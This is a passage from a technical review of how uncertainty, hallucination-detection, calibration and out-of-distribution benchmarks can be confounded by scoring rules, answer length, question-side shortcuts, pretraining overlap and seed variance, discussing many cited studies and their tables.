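| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |

The last three scores come from the geometry of the model's internal activations. Semantic entropy ranks third for Llama and second for Mistral under ROUGE-L, but first for both under the judge.

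If ROUGE-L's mistakes were unrelated to the detectors' scores, a more accurate rule would move all the AUROCs further from 0.5. For Mistral, all six moved closer to 0.5, so the mistakes had probably made the detectors look better. This assumes the judge is more accurate than ROUGE-L. Human annotators checked 200 answers, and agreement with their consensus was 0.723 for the judge and 0.142 for ROUGE-L. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two rules disagreed, so the difference on ordinary answers would be smaller.

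The largest drop the paper reports is 45.9%, for perplexity with Mistral on NQ-Open, where AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. This percentage is calculated relative to the lower figure. Relative to the original AUROC, the drop is 31%.

The researchers also repeated sentences in Mistral's answers, which added length but no information. With four repetitions, the AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

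Using a judge still leaves some shared biases. Santilli and colleagues warn that if the same model is both the judge and part of the uncertainty method, its mistakes can affect both. Writing style could have a similar effect when a judge evaluates verbalized confidence.

Judges are also noisy. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that with a single judge, the standard deviation of a method's AUROC can reach 0.04, about as large as many differences between methods. Using four judges roughly halved it, and adding more beyond about ten helped little. They recommend calculating AUROC separately for each judge and averaging the results.

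A researcher could make a method look better by choosing the rule for scoring answers after seeing the results. In one study, perplexity was among the top three methods in 12.5% of cases when answers were scored by the average over several judges, and in 44.4% under the most favourable rule.

Some tasks need no judge because a program can check the answer. Ielanskyi and colleagues ran unit tests on code and, for text that had to satisfy certain constraints, checked those directly. On the constrained texts, most judges' scores produced a quite different ranking of the uncertainty methods from the exact check. Only the largest judges, with a prompt adapted to the task, produced a similar ranking.

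### Comparing answers of similar length

Researchers can also keep the rule and compare only answers of similar length. In the example with 200 answers, the length-only score has an AUROC of 0.50 within each group because it can't distinguish two answers in the same group. The useful score has an AUROC of 0.64 in each group, so it correctly ranks above the length-only score even though the rule still makes the same mistakes.

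*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) checks whether answer length explains the performance of a detector called the Latent Critic and a baseline called the External Judge. It splits the answers into four equal groups by length. The Latent Critic's AUROC was between 0.955 and 0.980 in every group, against 0.894 to 0.968 for the baseline. Length therefore can't explain much of the Latent Critic's performance on short answers, where the groups span only about 40 characters. The group of longest answers runs from 174 to 854 characters, so length could still affect the results there. On the 31 longest answers, the AUROC was 0.865 ± 0.080, which is too uncertain to compare the methods.

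Matching by length still compares different answers, and the longer ones may come from harder questions. *U-Space* (2026) tests the effect of length more directly by lengthening the model's written reasoning while keeping the question and the final answer fixed. The added text contains no information that should change the model's certainty, yet some uncertainty measures rose and others fell. The paper attributes this to how each measure combines the tokens. For example, a sum grows with every uncertain token, while an average falls if the extra tokens are easy to predict.

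### When length is a legitimate sign of error

Models may really write more when they are wrong, so a detector that uses length isn't necessarily exploiting a flaw in the benchmark. They may add detail to support a false claim, or an early mistake may lead to others. In *The Illusion of Progress*, wrong answers tended to be longer under the judge's labels too. With five example answers in the prompt, the average length of several sampled answers gave an AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, close to semantic entropy's 0.732.

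Mathematics provides better evidence because checking the final answer leaves little room for a bias against long answers. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.838 to 0.929 for length alone on MATH-500 across eight models. The average was almost the same for models with special training in reasoning (0.872) and models without it (0.878).

However, the relationship varies by benchmark and model. On a different benchmark, length's AUROC was 0.079 to 0.220 lower for all eight models. *Cross-Lingual Reusability of LLM Pipelines* (2026) found that wrong answers from Claude Opus 4.6 in standard mode had a median length of 58 tokens, compared with 40 for right answers, but GPT-5.1's median length was shorter for wrong answers than for right ones.

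Comparing answers of similar length measures what a detector adds beyond length. It can't establish whether length itself is a valid signal, and it discards that signal even when it is real. To test whether it is, researchers need labels that don't depend on length, from human annotators or an exact check. If length still predicts errors under those labels, a detector can reasonably use it, but a complicated detector should perform better than length alone.

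### Predicting errors from the question alone

A detector may also learn which questions are hard without learning anything from the model's response to them. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) tested this in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* by removing all access to the model's activations. They trained a classifier to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly, using only the questions as encoded by a small, separate text encoder (22.7 million parameters). The classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 on six datasets.

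Several shortcuts could explain this. The model may be more accurate on science questions than on history questions, so the topic alone would predict its accuracy, much as a lake in the background of a photograph can predict that the bird is a waterbird. A question with two options is easier to guess than an open one. Some questions have several right answers, but the benchmark lists only one and marks the others wrong.

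On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, Seo and colleagues then used different topics for training and testing. The table gives AUROC:

| Input to the detector | Shared topics | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.826 | 0.576 |
| Llama-3-8B's activations | 0.888 | 0.703 |
| Llama-3-8B's confidence in a one-word answer | 0.692 | 0.731 |

The activation probe is clearly best on familiar topics but performs worse than a single confidence value on new ones. Most of its apparent advantage probably came from learning the topics.

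Seo and colleagues subtract the question-only classifier's AUROC from the probe's to estimate what the probe learns from the model itself, and get 0.06 on familiar topics and 0.13 on new ones. These differences are only a rough guide, because the probe has less room to improve on the question-only AUROC of 0.83 on familiar topics than on the 0.58 on new ones. The larger difference on new topics therefore doesn't show that the probe uses more information about the model there. The question-only classifier also trains on Llama's successes and failures, so it can learn which topics Llama is weak on. This knowledge is useful in an application with the same mix of topics.

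It is therefore important to test on new topics or a new dataset in addition to using the question-only baseline. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) likewise recommends using simple baselines and testing on a different dataset from the one used for training or tuning.

### Rewording the prompt

Paraphrasing the prompt tests whether a result depends on one wording. Paraphrasing usually changes both the answers and the confidence values, so it is a less controlled test than replacing the correctness rule.

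*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four kinds of prompts on models trained to reason before answering: a plain request, a request to analyse step by step, a request for a confidence at every step, and a request for several guesses. The choice of prompt hardly changed average accuracy or the calibration of verbalized confidence, perhaps because these models reason in any case.

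Prompts had a larger effect in *The Illusion of Progress*, which used ordinary models and other scores. Adding five example answers to the prompt raised the AUROC of length-normalised entropy for Llama from 0.547 to 0.738 with ROUGE-L scoring, and from 0.617 to 0.759 with the judge. The examples showed the model the expected format, so some of the ROUGE-L gain may come from answers that matched the reference answers more closely. The gain with the judge suggests that the uncertainty score also improved.

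The wording of a confidence request can affect calibration even when the wording of the question doesn't. Keeping the answer fixed and rewording only the request tests this more cleanly. Mei and colleagues gave a model's reasoning to a new copy of the model and asked how likely the answer was to be right. A neutral request slightly worsened average ECE. Telling the copy to look for flaws improved average ECE, especially for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident.

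*Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests how adding or suppressing confidence-related phrases in a model's reasoning affects confidence. It rules out reasoning length as the main explanation for changes in confidence because the two were not consistently related. But when reasoning length was similar, average confidence was nearly the same whether or not the phrases were changed, so this comparison gives little evidence that the phrases were the cause either.

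### How training changes confidence

These ablations keep the model fixed. Researchers can also keep the benchmark fixed and change the last stage of training. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained it on the same mathematics problems in three ways:

- **Supervised fine-tuning:** The model imitates correct solutions written by a larger model.
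- **Reinforcement learning:** The model writes its own solutions and gets a reward for each right final answer.
- **On-policy distillation:** The model writes its own solutions, and the larger model guides it token by token.

They measured confidence by how sharply the model's probabilities concentrate on a few next tokens. Before any reasoning, they tested whether confidence predicts which problems the model will solve. After the reasoning, they tested whether a vote among the most confident tenth of its solutions is more accurate than a vote among all of them. These are averages over four benchmarks:

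| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, vote among all | Accuracy, most confident tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Li, Du and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning gives the least useful confidence before reasoning and the most useful afterwards. The AUROC of 0.320 before reasoning makes the score harmful as it stands, but reversing the score would give 0.680, the highest in the column, so the confidence still contains information about difficulty.

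The gain from voting among confident solutions is also uneven. More than half of it comes from AIME 2025, where accuracy rose from 29.3% to 40.7%, or about three more problems out of 30. Using only a tenth of the solutions leaves fewer votes, which could lower accuracy even if selecting by confidence did no harm. A vote among a random tenth would show how much of the decline for the other two methods comes from having fewer votes.

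Confidence during the reasoning was most useful after supervised fine-tuning on the competition problems. For the fine-tuned model, stopping low-confidence solutions early, using 30% of the full token budget, raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 18.8% to 26.9%. After reinforcement learning, accuracy rose only from 21.6% to 22.9%. The same training method can therefore be best or worst depending on when researchers measure confidence. The comparison uses the same starting model and problems throughout, but only two of the methods learn from a larger model, so the methods differ in more than the reward.

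*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) better isolates the effect of the reward. It reports that ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning worsened calibration, and that adding a reward for calibrated confidence improved calibration while keeping accuracy high. This makes sense because a reward based only on correctness is the same whether the model states a confidence of 0.5 or 0.99.

Fine-tuning for reasoning can make models worse at abstaining from unanswerable questions, according to AbstentionBench, an earlier benchmark cited in *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

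### Does more reasoning improve calibration?

Many models have a setting for how much they reason before answering, which researchers can vary without retraining. Mei and colleagues compared low, medium and high settings on o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA's factual questions, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose more.

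Accuracy could explain much of this pattern. If a model always states a confidence of 0.9 and is right less often than that, its ECE is 0.9 minus its accuracy. Any gain in accuracy then improves calibration, even if the model is no better at recognising its mistakes. Also reporting AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, would help distinguish gains in accuracy from gains in recognising mistakes.

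Mei and colleagues also looked at questions that the models got wrong at every setting. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE equals the average confidence. More reasoning raised this confidence by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Confidence may also have risen on the right answers, where an increase would help.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues found some benefit with GPT-5 on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Its Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high (lower is better). They take this as evidence that reasoning effort improves calibration. But the Brier score also rewards accuracy, and going from standard to high effort made it slightly worse. Their scoring rule may matter as well, because it counts a refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence, and OpenAI's models refused some questions about the wording of books.

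*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash's overconfidence on climate statements rose from 6% without reasoning to 21.3% with a reasoning budget of 384 tokens. However, the model had to predict how confident human experts were in each statement, not whether its own answer was right, so the result doesn't contradict the one for GPT-5.

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked models to estimate quantities and give ranges that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The ranges contained it no more than 44% of the time for any combination of model and reasoning effort. More effort had no significant effect overall, improving results for some models and worsening them for others. Models without reasoning were about as overconfident, so reasoning is unlikely to be the main cause of the overconfidence.

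The effect of reasoning also depends on the confidence score. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) compares vision-language models with and without reasoning on 16 model-dataset pairs. Reasoning usually made MSP less well calibrated. For InternVL3-9B on MathVista, for example, its ECE rose from 0.047 to 0.200. But reasoning improved the calibration of agreement between repeated answers in all 16 cases. MSP had the lowest ECE in 13 of the 16 cases without reasoning, while agreement had the lowest in 13 when the models reasoned.

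A likely explanation is that once a model has written an argument for an answer, it will almost certainly give that answer, even if the argument is wrong. Repeating the question lets the model produce a different argument. Researchers could test this by keeping one written argument fixed and sampling only the final answer. If the explanation is right, the repeated answers would nearly always agree, and agreement would lose its advantage over MSP.

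## Comparing many models that differ in architecture and pretraining

A controlled comparison, such as UIMNET's between ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, takes many training runs. It takes less computation to download networks that other people have trained, score them all on the same images and look for patterns. This approach can cover hundreds of networks, including some that few laboratories could afford to train. But the researchers don't choose how the networks differ. A transformer in a public collection often has more pretraining data, a newer training recipe and more weights than a convolutional network, and any of these could explain a difference in the scores.

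Pairs of networks that differ in only one property are much better evidence, because each pair amounts to a small ablation.

### How pretraining can look like architecture

Suppose a collection has 40 convolutional networks and 40 transformers, and AUROC for OOD detection depends only on the size of the pretraining dataset:

| | Small pretraining dataset | Large pretraining dataset | Average AUROC |
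|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 30 networks at 80% | 10 networks at 88% | 82% |
| Transformers | 10 networks at 80% | 30 networks at 88% | 86% |

The transformers lead by 4 points on average, but the lead vanishes within each column. Let $\alpha$ be the true effect of the architecture, $\delta$ the effect of the larger dataset, and $s_T$ and $s_C$ the shares of transformers and convolutional networks that had it. If the two effects simply add up,

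$$\text{observed difference} = \alpha + (s_T - s_C)\,\delta = 0 + (0.75 - 0.25) \times 8 = 4.$$

Comparing networks with the same pretraining removes the second term, but this requires networks of both architectures pretrained on the same dataset. If every transformer were pretrained on the large dataset and every convolutional network on the small one, the observed difference would be 8 points, and no analysis of these scores could separate the effects of architecture and pretraining.

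Models matched on size and pretraining data may well still differ in how well they detect out-of-distribution inputs. In *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) compared a ResNet-50 with a small vision transformer of similar size, both pretrained on ImageNet-1K with labels. They trained only a new final layer for each on CIFAR-100. When they used MSP to detect photographs of 30 ImageNet classes, AUROC was 80.0% for the ResNet and 89.5% for the transformer. The pretraining data can't explain this gap, but differences in the training recipes might.

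### Matched pairs among 523 ImageNet classifiers

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Which Models Are Innately Best at Uncertainty Estimation?*, scored 484 public ImageNet classifiers and concluded that the vision transformer was by far the best architecture. They later split the paper in two, added more networks, and narrowed the conclusion to a subset of vision transformers with particular training recipes.

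Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, cover ordinary ImageNet images, with 523 classifiers and mostly MSP as the confidence score. AUROC for right against wrong answers ranged from 77% to 88%, with a median of 85%. Some of their findings come from matched comparisons:

| Change | What they compared | AUROC | Calibration |
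|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Same architecture and recipe, with and without it | Almost always better, with the largest median gain | Largest improvement in ECE |
| Pretraining on ImageNet-21k | Same architecture and recipe, with and without it | Little change | Slightly better |
| Temperature scaling | The same network before and after | Usually better | Usually better, sometimes worse |
| MC dropout | The same network with and without it | Worse by 0.7 to 2.3 points in all 11 networks | Not measured |

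Distillation trains a network to reproduce the class probabilities of another network, its teacher. It helped even when the teacher had much worse AUROC and ECE. In one set of pairs, the distilled network was also a pruned version of its teacher, with some weights removed. Pruning without distillation brought no improvement, so distillation probably caused the gain. Galil and colleagues leave open why distillation works. It may work because the teacher's probabilities act as soft labels that vary with how ambiguous each image is, whereas label smoothing softens all labels uniformly.

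The evidence on pretraining is less consistent. One appendix reports that pretraining on ImageNet-21k slightly lowered AUROC, while another reports an average gain of 0.16 points over eight pairs of transformers. Both effects are small compared with the 11-point range across all the classifiers.

The MC dropout comparison uses entropy as the score with dropout and MSP without it, so the drop in AUROC may come partly from the switch to entropy.

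With temperature scaling, AUROC tended to improve when the fitted temperature was below 1 and to fall when it was above 1, but calibration showed no such pattern.

### Is the transformer or its training recipe responsible?

The best vision transformer was 99% accurate on the 47% of images where it was most confident. No other architecture reached 99% accuracy on more than 30% of the images. But transformers trained with other recipes did much worse, so the architecture alone can't explain the result.

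Pretraining on more data doesn't explain it either. Plex L, a large modified transformer pretrained on 4 billion images, had an AUROC of 87.7%, compared with 88.5% for a smaller transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k. One of the successful recipes used no pretraining.

Galil and colleagues list the settings of seven recipes. These are the most informative ones:

| Recipe | ImageNet-21k pretraining | Batch size | Dropout | CutMix | Among the best? |
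|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ViT | Yes | 4,096 | Yes | No | Yes |
| ViT with adapted augmentation | Yes | 4,096 | Yes | No | Yes |
| ViT with the SAM optimiser | No | 4,096 | Yes | No | Yes |
| DeiT | No | 1,024 | No | Yes | No |
| DeiT III | No | 2,048 | No | Yes | No |
| DeiT III, pretrained | Yes | 2,048 | No | Yes | No |
| Torchvision | No | 512 | No | Yes | No |

They name batch size as the only remaining possible explanation, though they doubt that a factor of two could matter so much. However, dropout, CutMix and the length of the warm-up (the initial phase in which the learning rate rises) also perfectly separate the successful recipes from the others.

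CutMix pastes part of one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion, so it softens labels much as mixup does. Galil and colleagues rule out advanced augmentation as the source of the advantage because some of the best recipes didn't use it. That is a good argument, but one would expect the same result if CutMix did harm. Seven recipes aren't enough to separate the effects of four settings that change together. Retraining one transformer with each setting changed in turn could separate them.

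### The effect of size depends on the family

Across all the classifiers, the number of weights had almost no correlation with ECE. Within families of related architectures, the correlations were often strong but pointed in different directions. In this table of rank correlations, a positive value means that larger networks did better:

| Family | Networks | Size and AUROC | Size and calibration |
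|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, successful recipes | 31 | 0.50 | −0.67 |
| XCiT, without distillation | 28 | −0.79 | 0.94 |
| XCiT, with distillation | 28 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| ResNet | 33 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| DLA | 10 | 0.77 | −0.90 |

Larger networks were better calibrated among XCiTs without distillation and worse calibrated among DLAs. Opposite trends like these can produce a near-zero correlation over the whole collection even when size matters within families. Size and distillation also interact in XCiTs, where distillation reverses the relationship between size and AUROC. However, some families are small, and networks within a family can share a training recipe, so they aren't independent observations.

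### Detecting new classes at eleven levels of difficulty

*A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023), the other half of the split paper, tested 525 classifiers on classes absent from their training data. The researchers wanted to avoid a flaw in ImageNet-O, an older test set whose creators had selected images that fooled a ResNet-50 using MSP. Unsurprisingly, the ResNet-50 did worst of all 525 networks on ImageNet-O. That set is also no longer especially hard, since Rozumnyi and colleagues report a best FPR95 of 18.0% on it with the newer EVA02-L network.

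The alternative is a separate test for every network:

1. Take classes from ImageNet-21k, remove those that overlap with ImageNet-1K, and select 200 images of each remaining class.
2. Use 150 of these images to measure the network's average confidence on the class.
3. Sort the classes by this average and form overlapping groups of 1,000 neighbouring classes.
4. Choose eleven groups, from the easiest (level 0) to the hardest (level 10), and compute AUROC on the other 50 images per class.

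Tailoring the test makes comparisons between networks harder to interpret. Suppose network A does better on its own hardest group, $H_A$, than network B does on its own, $H_B$. If $H_A$ really gives A its lowest AUROC, then

$$\text{AUROC}_A(H_B) \ge \text{AUROC}_A(H_A) > \text{AUROC}_B(H_B).$$

So A also beats B on B's hardest classes. But B may still beat A on $H_A$, and the argument doesn't cover the levels between the two extremes.

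In matched pairs, distillation brought the largest gains at most difficulty levels above 3, while pretraining on ImageNet-21k helped more at levels 0 to 3. A test with only hard classes would not have shown the advantage of pretraining at the lower levels.

The remaining findings come from unmatched networks. The transformers with successful recipes again performed best, with ViT-L/32 leading at every level. Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.65 with average detection performance, but the correlation was only 0.34 to 0.43 among the most accurate fifth of networks, depending on the level, so accuracy is a poor guide for choosing among strong networks. In that group, AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was a better predictor, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.77.

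The best version of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, beat 96% of the other classifiers on average but fell below the median at level 10. Galil and colleagues suspect that its use of class names is the cause. CLIP may mistake other butterflies for monarch butterflies even when they look quite different, because the names share the word "butterfly".

The effect of the score also depended on the network. Replacing MSP with Max-Logit made detection worse for most classifiers but improved it by 10.6% for ViT-L/32, so averages over 13 convolutional networks may not apply to transformers. The study also used entropy without dropout as a control for MC dropout. Dropout added only a slight improvement at most of the levels.

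### Failure detection with two backbones

The new-class tests don't penalise a network for being confident in a wrong answer about a familiar class. Jaeger and colleagues see this as one of three pitfalls, because many papers present methods for catching a classifier's errors but then test whether a score detects unfamiliar data. The second is that separate research communities use different metrics and baselines, so methods with the same purpose are rarely compared. The third is that most tests cover only ordinary images or new classes and leave out changes in appearance that also cause errors.

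Their own benchmark uses six datasets, including wildlife camera photographs (iWildCam) and microscope images of tissue. It tests classifiers on ordinary images, images with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, images from unseen subclasses of known classes, and images from new classes. For new classes, they leave out the classifier's mistakes on familiar images, so the score measures only whether the method rejects images from the new classes.

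The Mahalanobis method came with its own backbone, the network that supplies the features. This was a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, while most of the other methods had used small convolutional networks. Jaeger and colleagues therefore also ran MSP and several other scores on the transformer. The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000 (lower is better):

| Training data and test | MSP, convolutional | Mahalanobis, transformer | MSP, transformer |
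|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ordinary images | 70.2 | 21.4 | 14.2 |
| CIFAR-100, unseen subclasses | 230 | 158 | 70.0 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 289 | 83.4 | 69.0 |
| CIFAR-100, new classes from CIFAR-10 | 312 | 219 | 238 |
| iWildCam, ordinary images | 62.3 | 188 | 86.1 |
| iWildCam, new classes | 217 | 360 | 267 |

With the same backbone, the Mahalanobis score beats MSP on CIFAR-100 only for new classes. Without the last column, it would seem to win every CIFAR-100 test. Overall, MSP, with or without MC dropout, was the best score or close to it on ordinary images and on every shift except new classes.

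Most of the transformer's advantage came from making fewer mistakes. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy was 91.6%, compared with 73.3% for the convolutional network, but its AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was only 90.3%, compared with 87.3%. On iWildCam, the transformer was less accurate and had a worse AURC. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that iWildCam's photographs may be too different from ImageNet for the pretraining to help.

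The backbone also changed the effect of MC dropout. On tissue images with a shift, dropout raised the AURC of MSP from 143 to 151 for the convolutional network and from 62.5 to 304 for the transformer. The two backbones differ in both architecture and pretraining, so these experiments can't show which was responsible.

Galil and colleagues object to AURC, the metric that Jaeger and colleagues recommend, because it can favour a classifier for its accuracy alone. In their example, EfficientNetV2-XL has better accuracy and AURC than a transformer trained with SAM. But EfficientNetV2-XL never reaches 95% accuracy, however many uncertain images it rejects, while the transformer reaches it whenever it answers fewer than half of the images. AURC is suitable when the goal is few undetected mistakes overall. AUROC is more useful for studying how well a backbone ranks its answers, and accuracy at a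 fixed rejection rate is better than either if the application has a known limit on rejections.

### Calibration under shift with and without pretraining

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained their own networks, which gave them more control than a public collection would. Their eight tasks use realistic shifts, such as new hospitals, scanners and locations. For each task, they trained six architectures from scratch and fine-tuned four or five foundation models (large networks with broad pretraining, such as CLIP and DINOv2). They repeated this with five loss functions, for a total of 420 models. That is one model per combination of task, network and loss function, so they seem not to have repeated runs with different seeds.

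The fine-tuned foundation models were better calibrated than the networks trained from scratch, on both ordinary and shifted images and with every calibration method. To test whether size explained this, Roschewitz and colleagues compared the same transformer, ViT-B, starting from either random weights or DINOv2's pretrained weights. The pretrained version was better calibrated, and among networks trained from scratch, calibration tended to get worse as size increased. Pretraining is a much better explanation than size, though the comparison doesn't show which aspect of pretraining matters.

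Adding some unrelated images when fitting the temperature was the most effective way to improve single networks' calibration under shift. Roschewitz and colleagues used photographs of textures, numbering about 10% of the ordinary calibration images, and gave each a target with equal probability for every class. This worked at least as well as a more complicated method designed for shifted data.

But it often made calibration worse on ordinary images. Uniform targets lead to a higher temperature, which lowers confidence everywhere. Suppose a classifier has a confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 90% on ordinary images, and a confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 70% on shifted ones. Its ECE is 0 on the ordinary images and 0.10 on the shifted ones. If a higher temperature lowers the two confidences to 0.84 and 0.73, ECE rises to 0.06 on the ordinary images and falls to 0.03 on the shifted ones.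 The classifier was overconfident only on the shifted images, so a single temperature can't correct this without making it underconfident on the ordinary ones.

For networks trained from scratch without post-hoc calibration, combining label smoothing with a penalty on confident predictions gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight datasets. After post-hoc calibration, no loss function was consistently better than ordinary cross-entropy.

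### Why calibrating before ensembling can help

Roschewitz and colleagues also built ensembles from random sets of three models. On shifted images, fitting a temperature to each member before averaging always gave a lower ECE than fitting one temperature to the averaged predictions. On unshifted images, fitting one temperature after averaging was better for five of the eight datasets.

They don't explain this, but a likely reason is that averaging calibrated networks tends to produce underconfidence, as with CAMixup. On shifted images, this offsets some of the members' overconfidence. Calibrating the finished ensemble on ordinary images removes the underconfidence, and the offset with it. These invented numbers show the pattern:

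| Model | Ordinary images: accuracy, confidence | Error | Shifted images: accuracy, confidence | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One calibrated network | 90%, 0.90 | 0 | 70%, 0.80 | +0.10 |
| Ensemble, members calibrated first | 92%, 0.87 | −0.05 | 74%, 0.75 | +0.01 |
| Ensemble, calibrated after averaging | 92%, 0.92 | 0 | 74%, 0.81 | +0.07 |

This would also explain why adding texture images helped single networks but often harmed the calibration of ensembles, even on shifted images. If averaging has already lowered confidence enough, lowering it further makes the ensemble underconfident. Reporting confidence minus accuracy, with its sign, would test this explanation.

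### When pretraining included the OOD classes

Pretraining creates a further problem for OOD detection, because a class that is absent from the final training data may still be familiar from pretraining. In the 525-classifier study, all the OOD classes came from ImageNet-21k, and many of the best transformers had been pretrained to recognise ImageNet-21k classes. Galil and colleagues don't discuss this overlap. It can't explain all of the transformers' success, since those trained with SAM were also among the best and had no pretraining. But it makes the matched pairs harder to interpret, because pretraining may have helped by teaching the networks the OOD classes.

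The overlap can also make detection worse, depending on the pretraining method. Miyai and colleagues compared ResNet-50s pretrained on the same ImageNet images, either with labels or with self-supervised methods, which learn from the images alone. They then trained a final layer on CIFAR-10. The last two columns give the AUROC of MSP in percent:

| Pretraining method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | iSUN scenes | Classes from pretraining |
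|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 90.7% | 88.5 | 95.8 |
| BYOL, self-supervised | 92.2% | 87.6 | 86.0 |
| SwAV, self-supervised | 91.9% | 86.5 | 81.1 |
| MoCo v2, self-supervised | 90.4% | 87.2 | 69.4 |

The four networks have similar accuracy and detect iSUN scenes about equally well, but their AUROCs differ by 26 points on classes from the pretraining data. Miyai and colleagues explain that training with labels gathers each class into a compact cluster, which tends to stay apart from the CIFAR classes. Self-supervised features are more scattered, so some of the OOD images end up among the ID ones. A nearest-neighbour score, which compares features directly instead of using the final layer, avoided much of the problem.

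The comparison between columns is less clean, because the ImageNet photographs and the low-resolution iSUN scenes differ in more than their presence in pretraining.

More recent work finds signs of the same overlap on ImageNet-OOD, whose images also come from ImageNet-21k. Across 54 models, Li and colleagues saw a sharp rise in AUROC for those pretrained on ImageNet-21k, with hardly any change in ID accuracy. They attribute the rise to the wider range of features these models learn. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a new dataset for OOD detection, warns that such scores may be artificially high. The two views are compatible, because the advantage is real for a system that will encounter objects covered by its pretraining but is weak evidence of how well the system would detect objects that no part of it has seen.

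The choice of score can also change which pretraining looks best. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) compares many backbones on NINCO and other test sets. With a modified score, the relative Mahalanobis distance, some networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k did at least as well as versions also fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. Networks with accuracy more than 10% higher than others were often no better at detection.

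Changes in appearance raise a similar difficulty. According to *LAION-C* (2025), models trained on web-scale data have already seen the common types of image corruption, and their training data overlaps with collections of drawings and other styles. The benchmark therefore uses six specially designed distortions. Prior exposure could also explain some of the foundation models' advantage under shift in the study by Roschewitz and colleagues, especially on DomainNet, where the shifted images include clip art, paintings and sketches.

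None of these studies isolates the effect of overlap from the other benefits of pretraining. Researchers could do this by pretraining two copies of a network, one on the full dataset and one with the future OOD classes replaced by an equal number of images from other classes. After identical fine-tuning, they would test both copies on the removed classes and on another set that neither had seen. If the first copy were better only on the removed classes, the overlap would be the likely cause.

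## Repeating the same run with new seeds and training samples

Two copies of a network trained the same way will score slightly differently because training involves random choices. Researchers therefore have to compare an ablation's effect with the variation between runs that differ only in those choices. In UIMNET, for example, the largest drop in AUROC from spectral normalization was about the same size as the spread between three versions of the same classifier.

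*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter language model that differed only in their seed. Accuracy varied more between these runs than it did with any change to the data or the training recipe. By the paper's estimate, confirming its largest effect, 6.3 percentage points, would take about 11 seeds per version, and confirming an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of runs needed, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of that number.

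### Where the variation comes from

| Source | What differs between runs |
|---|---|
| Training seed | The starting weights, the order of the examples and the random augmentations |
| Training sample | The examples the model learns from |
| Test sample | The examples that determine the score |
| Hyperparameter choice | The settings that a search happens to select |

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay et al., 2021) measured these sources of variance on five tasks, including CIFAR-10 and two language tasks. The study varied one source at a time, with 200 runs for each source within training and 20 separate runs of each hyperparameter search. Resampling the data caused the most variance. The starting weights generally caused less than half as much, and hyperparameter search caused about as much as the starting weights.

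The resampling changed the training and test examples together, but the test sample probably accounts for most of the variation in results. If a classifier's true error rate is $e$, its measured error rate has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{e(1-e)/n}$ across random test sets of $n$ examples. This formula came close to the variation measured on the classification tasks. With an error rate of 10% and 1,000 test images, it gives 0.95 percentage points.

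*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) reports the opposite for individual predictions, where training randomness contributed more uncertainty than data sampling did. The two results are compatible because the choice of test images affects a benchmark score but can't affect the prediction for any one image.

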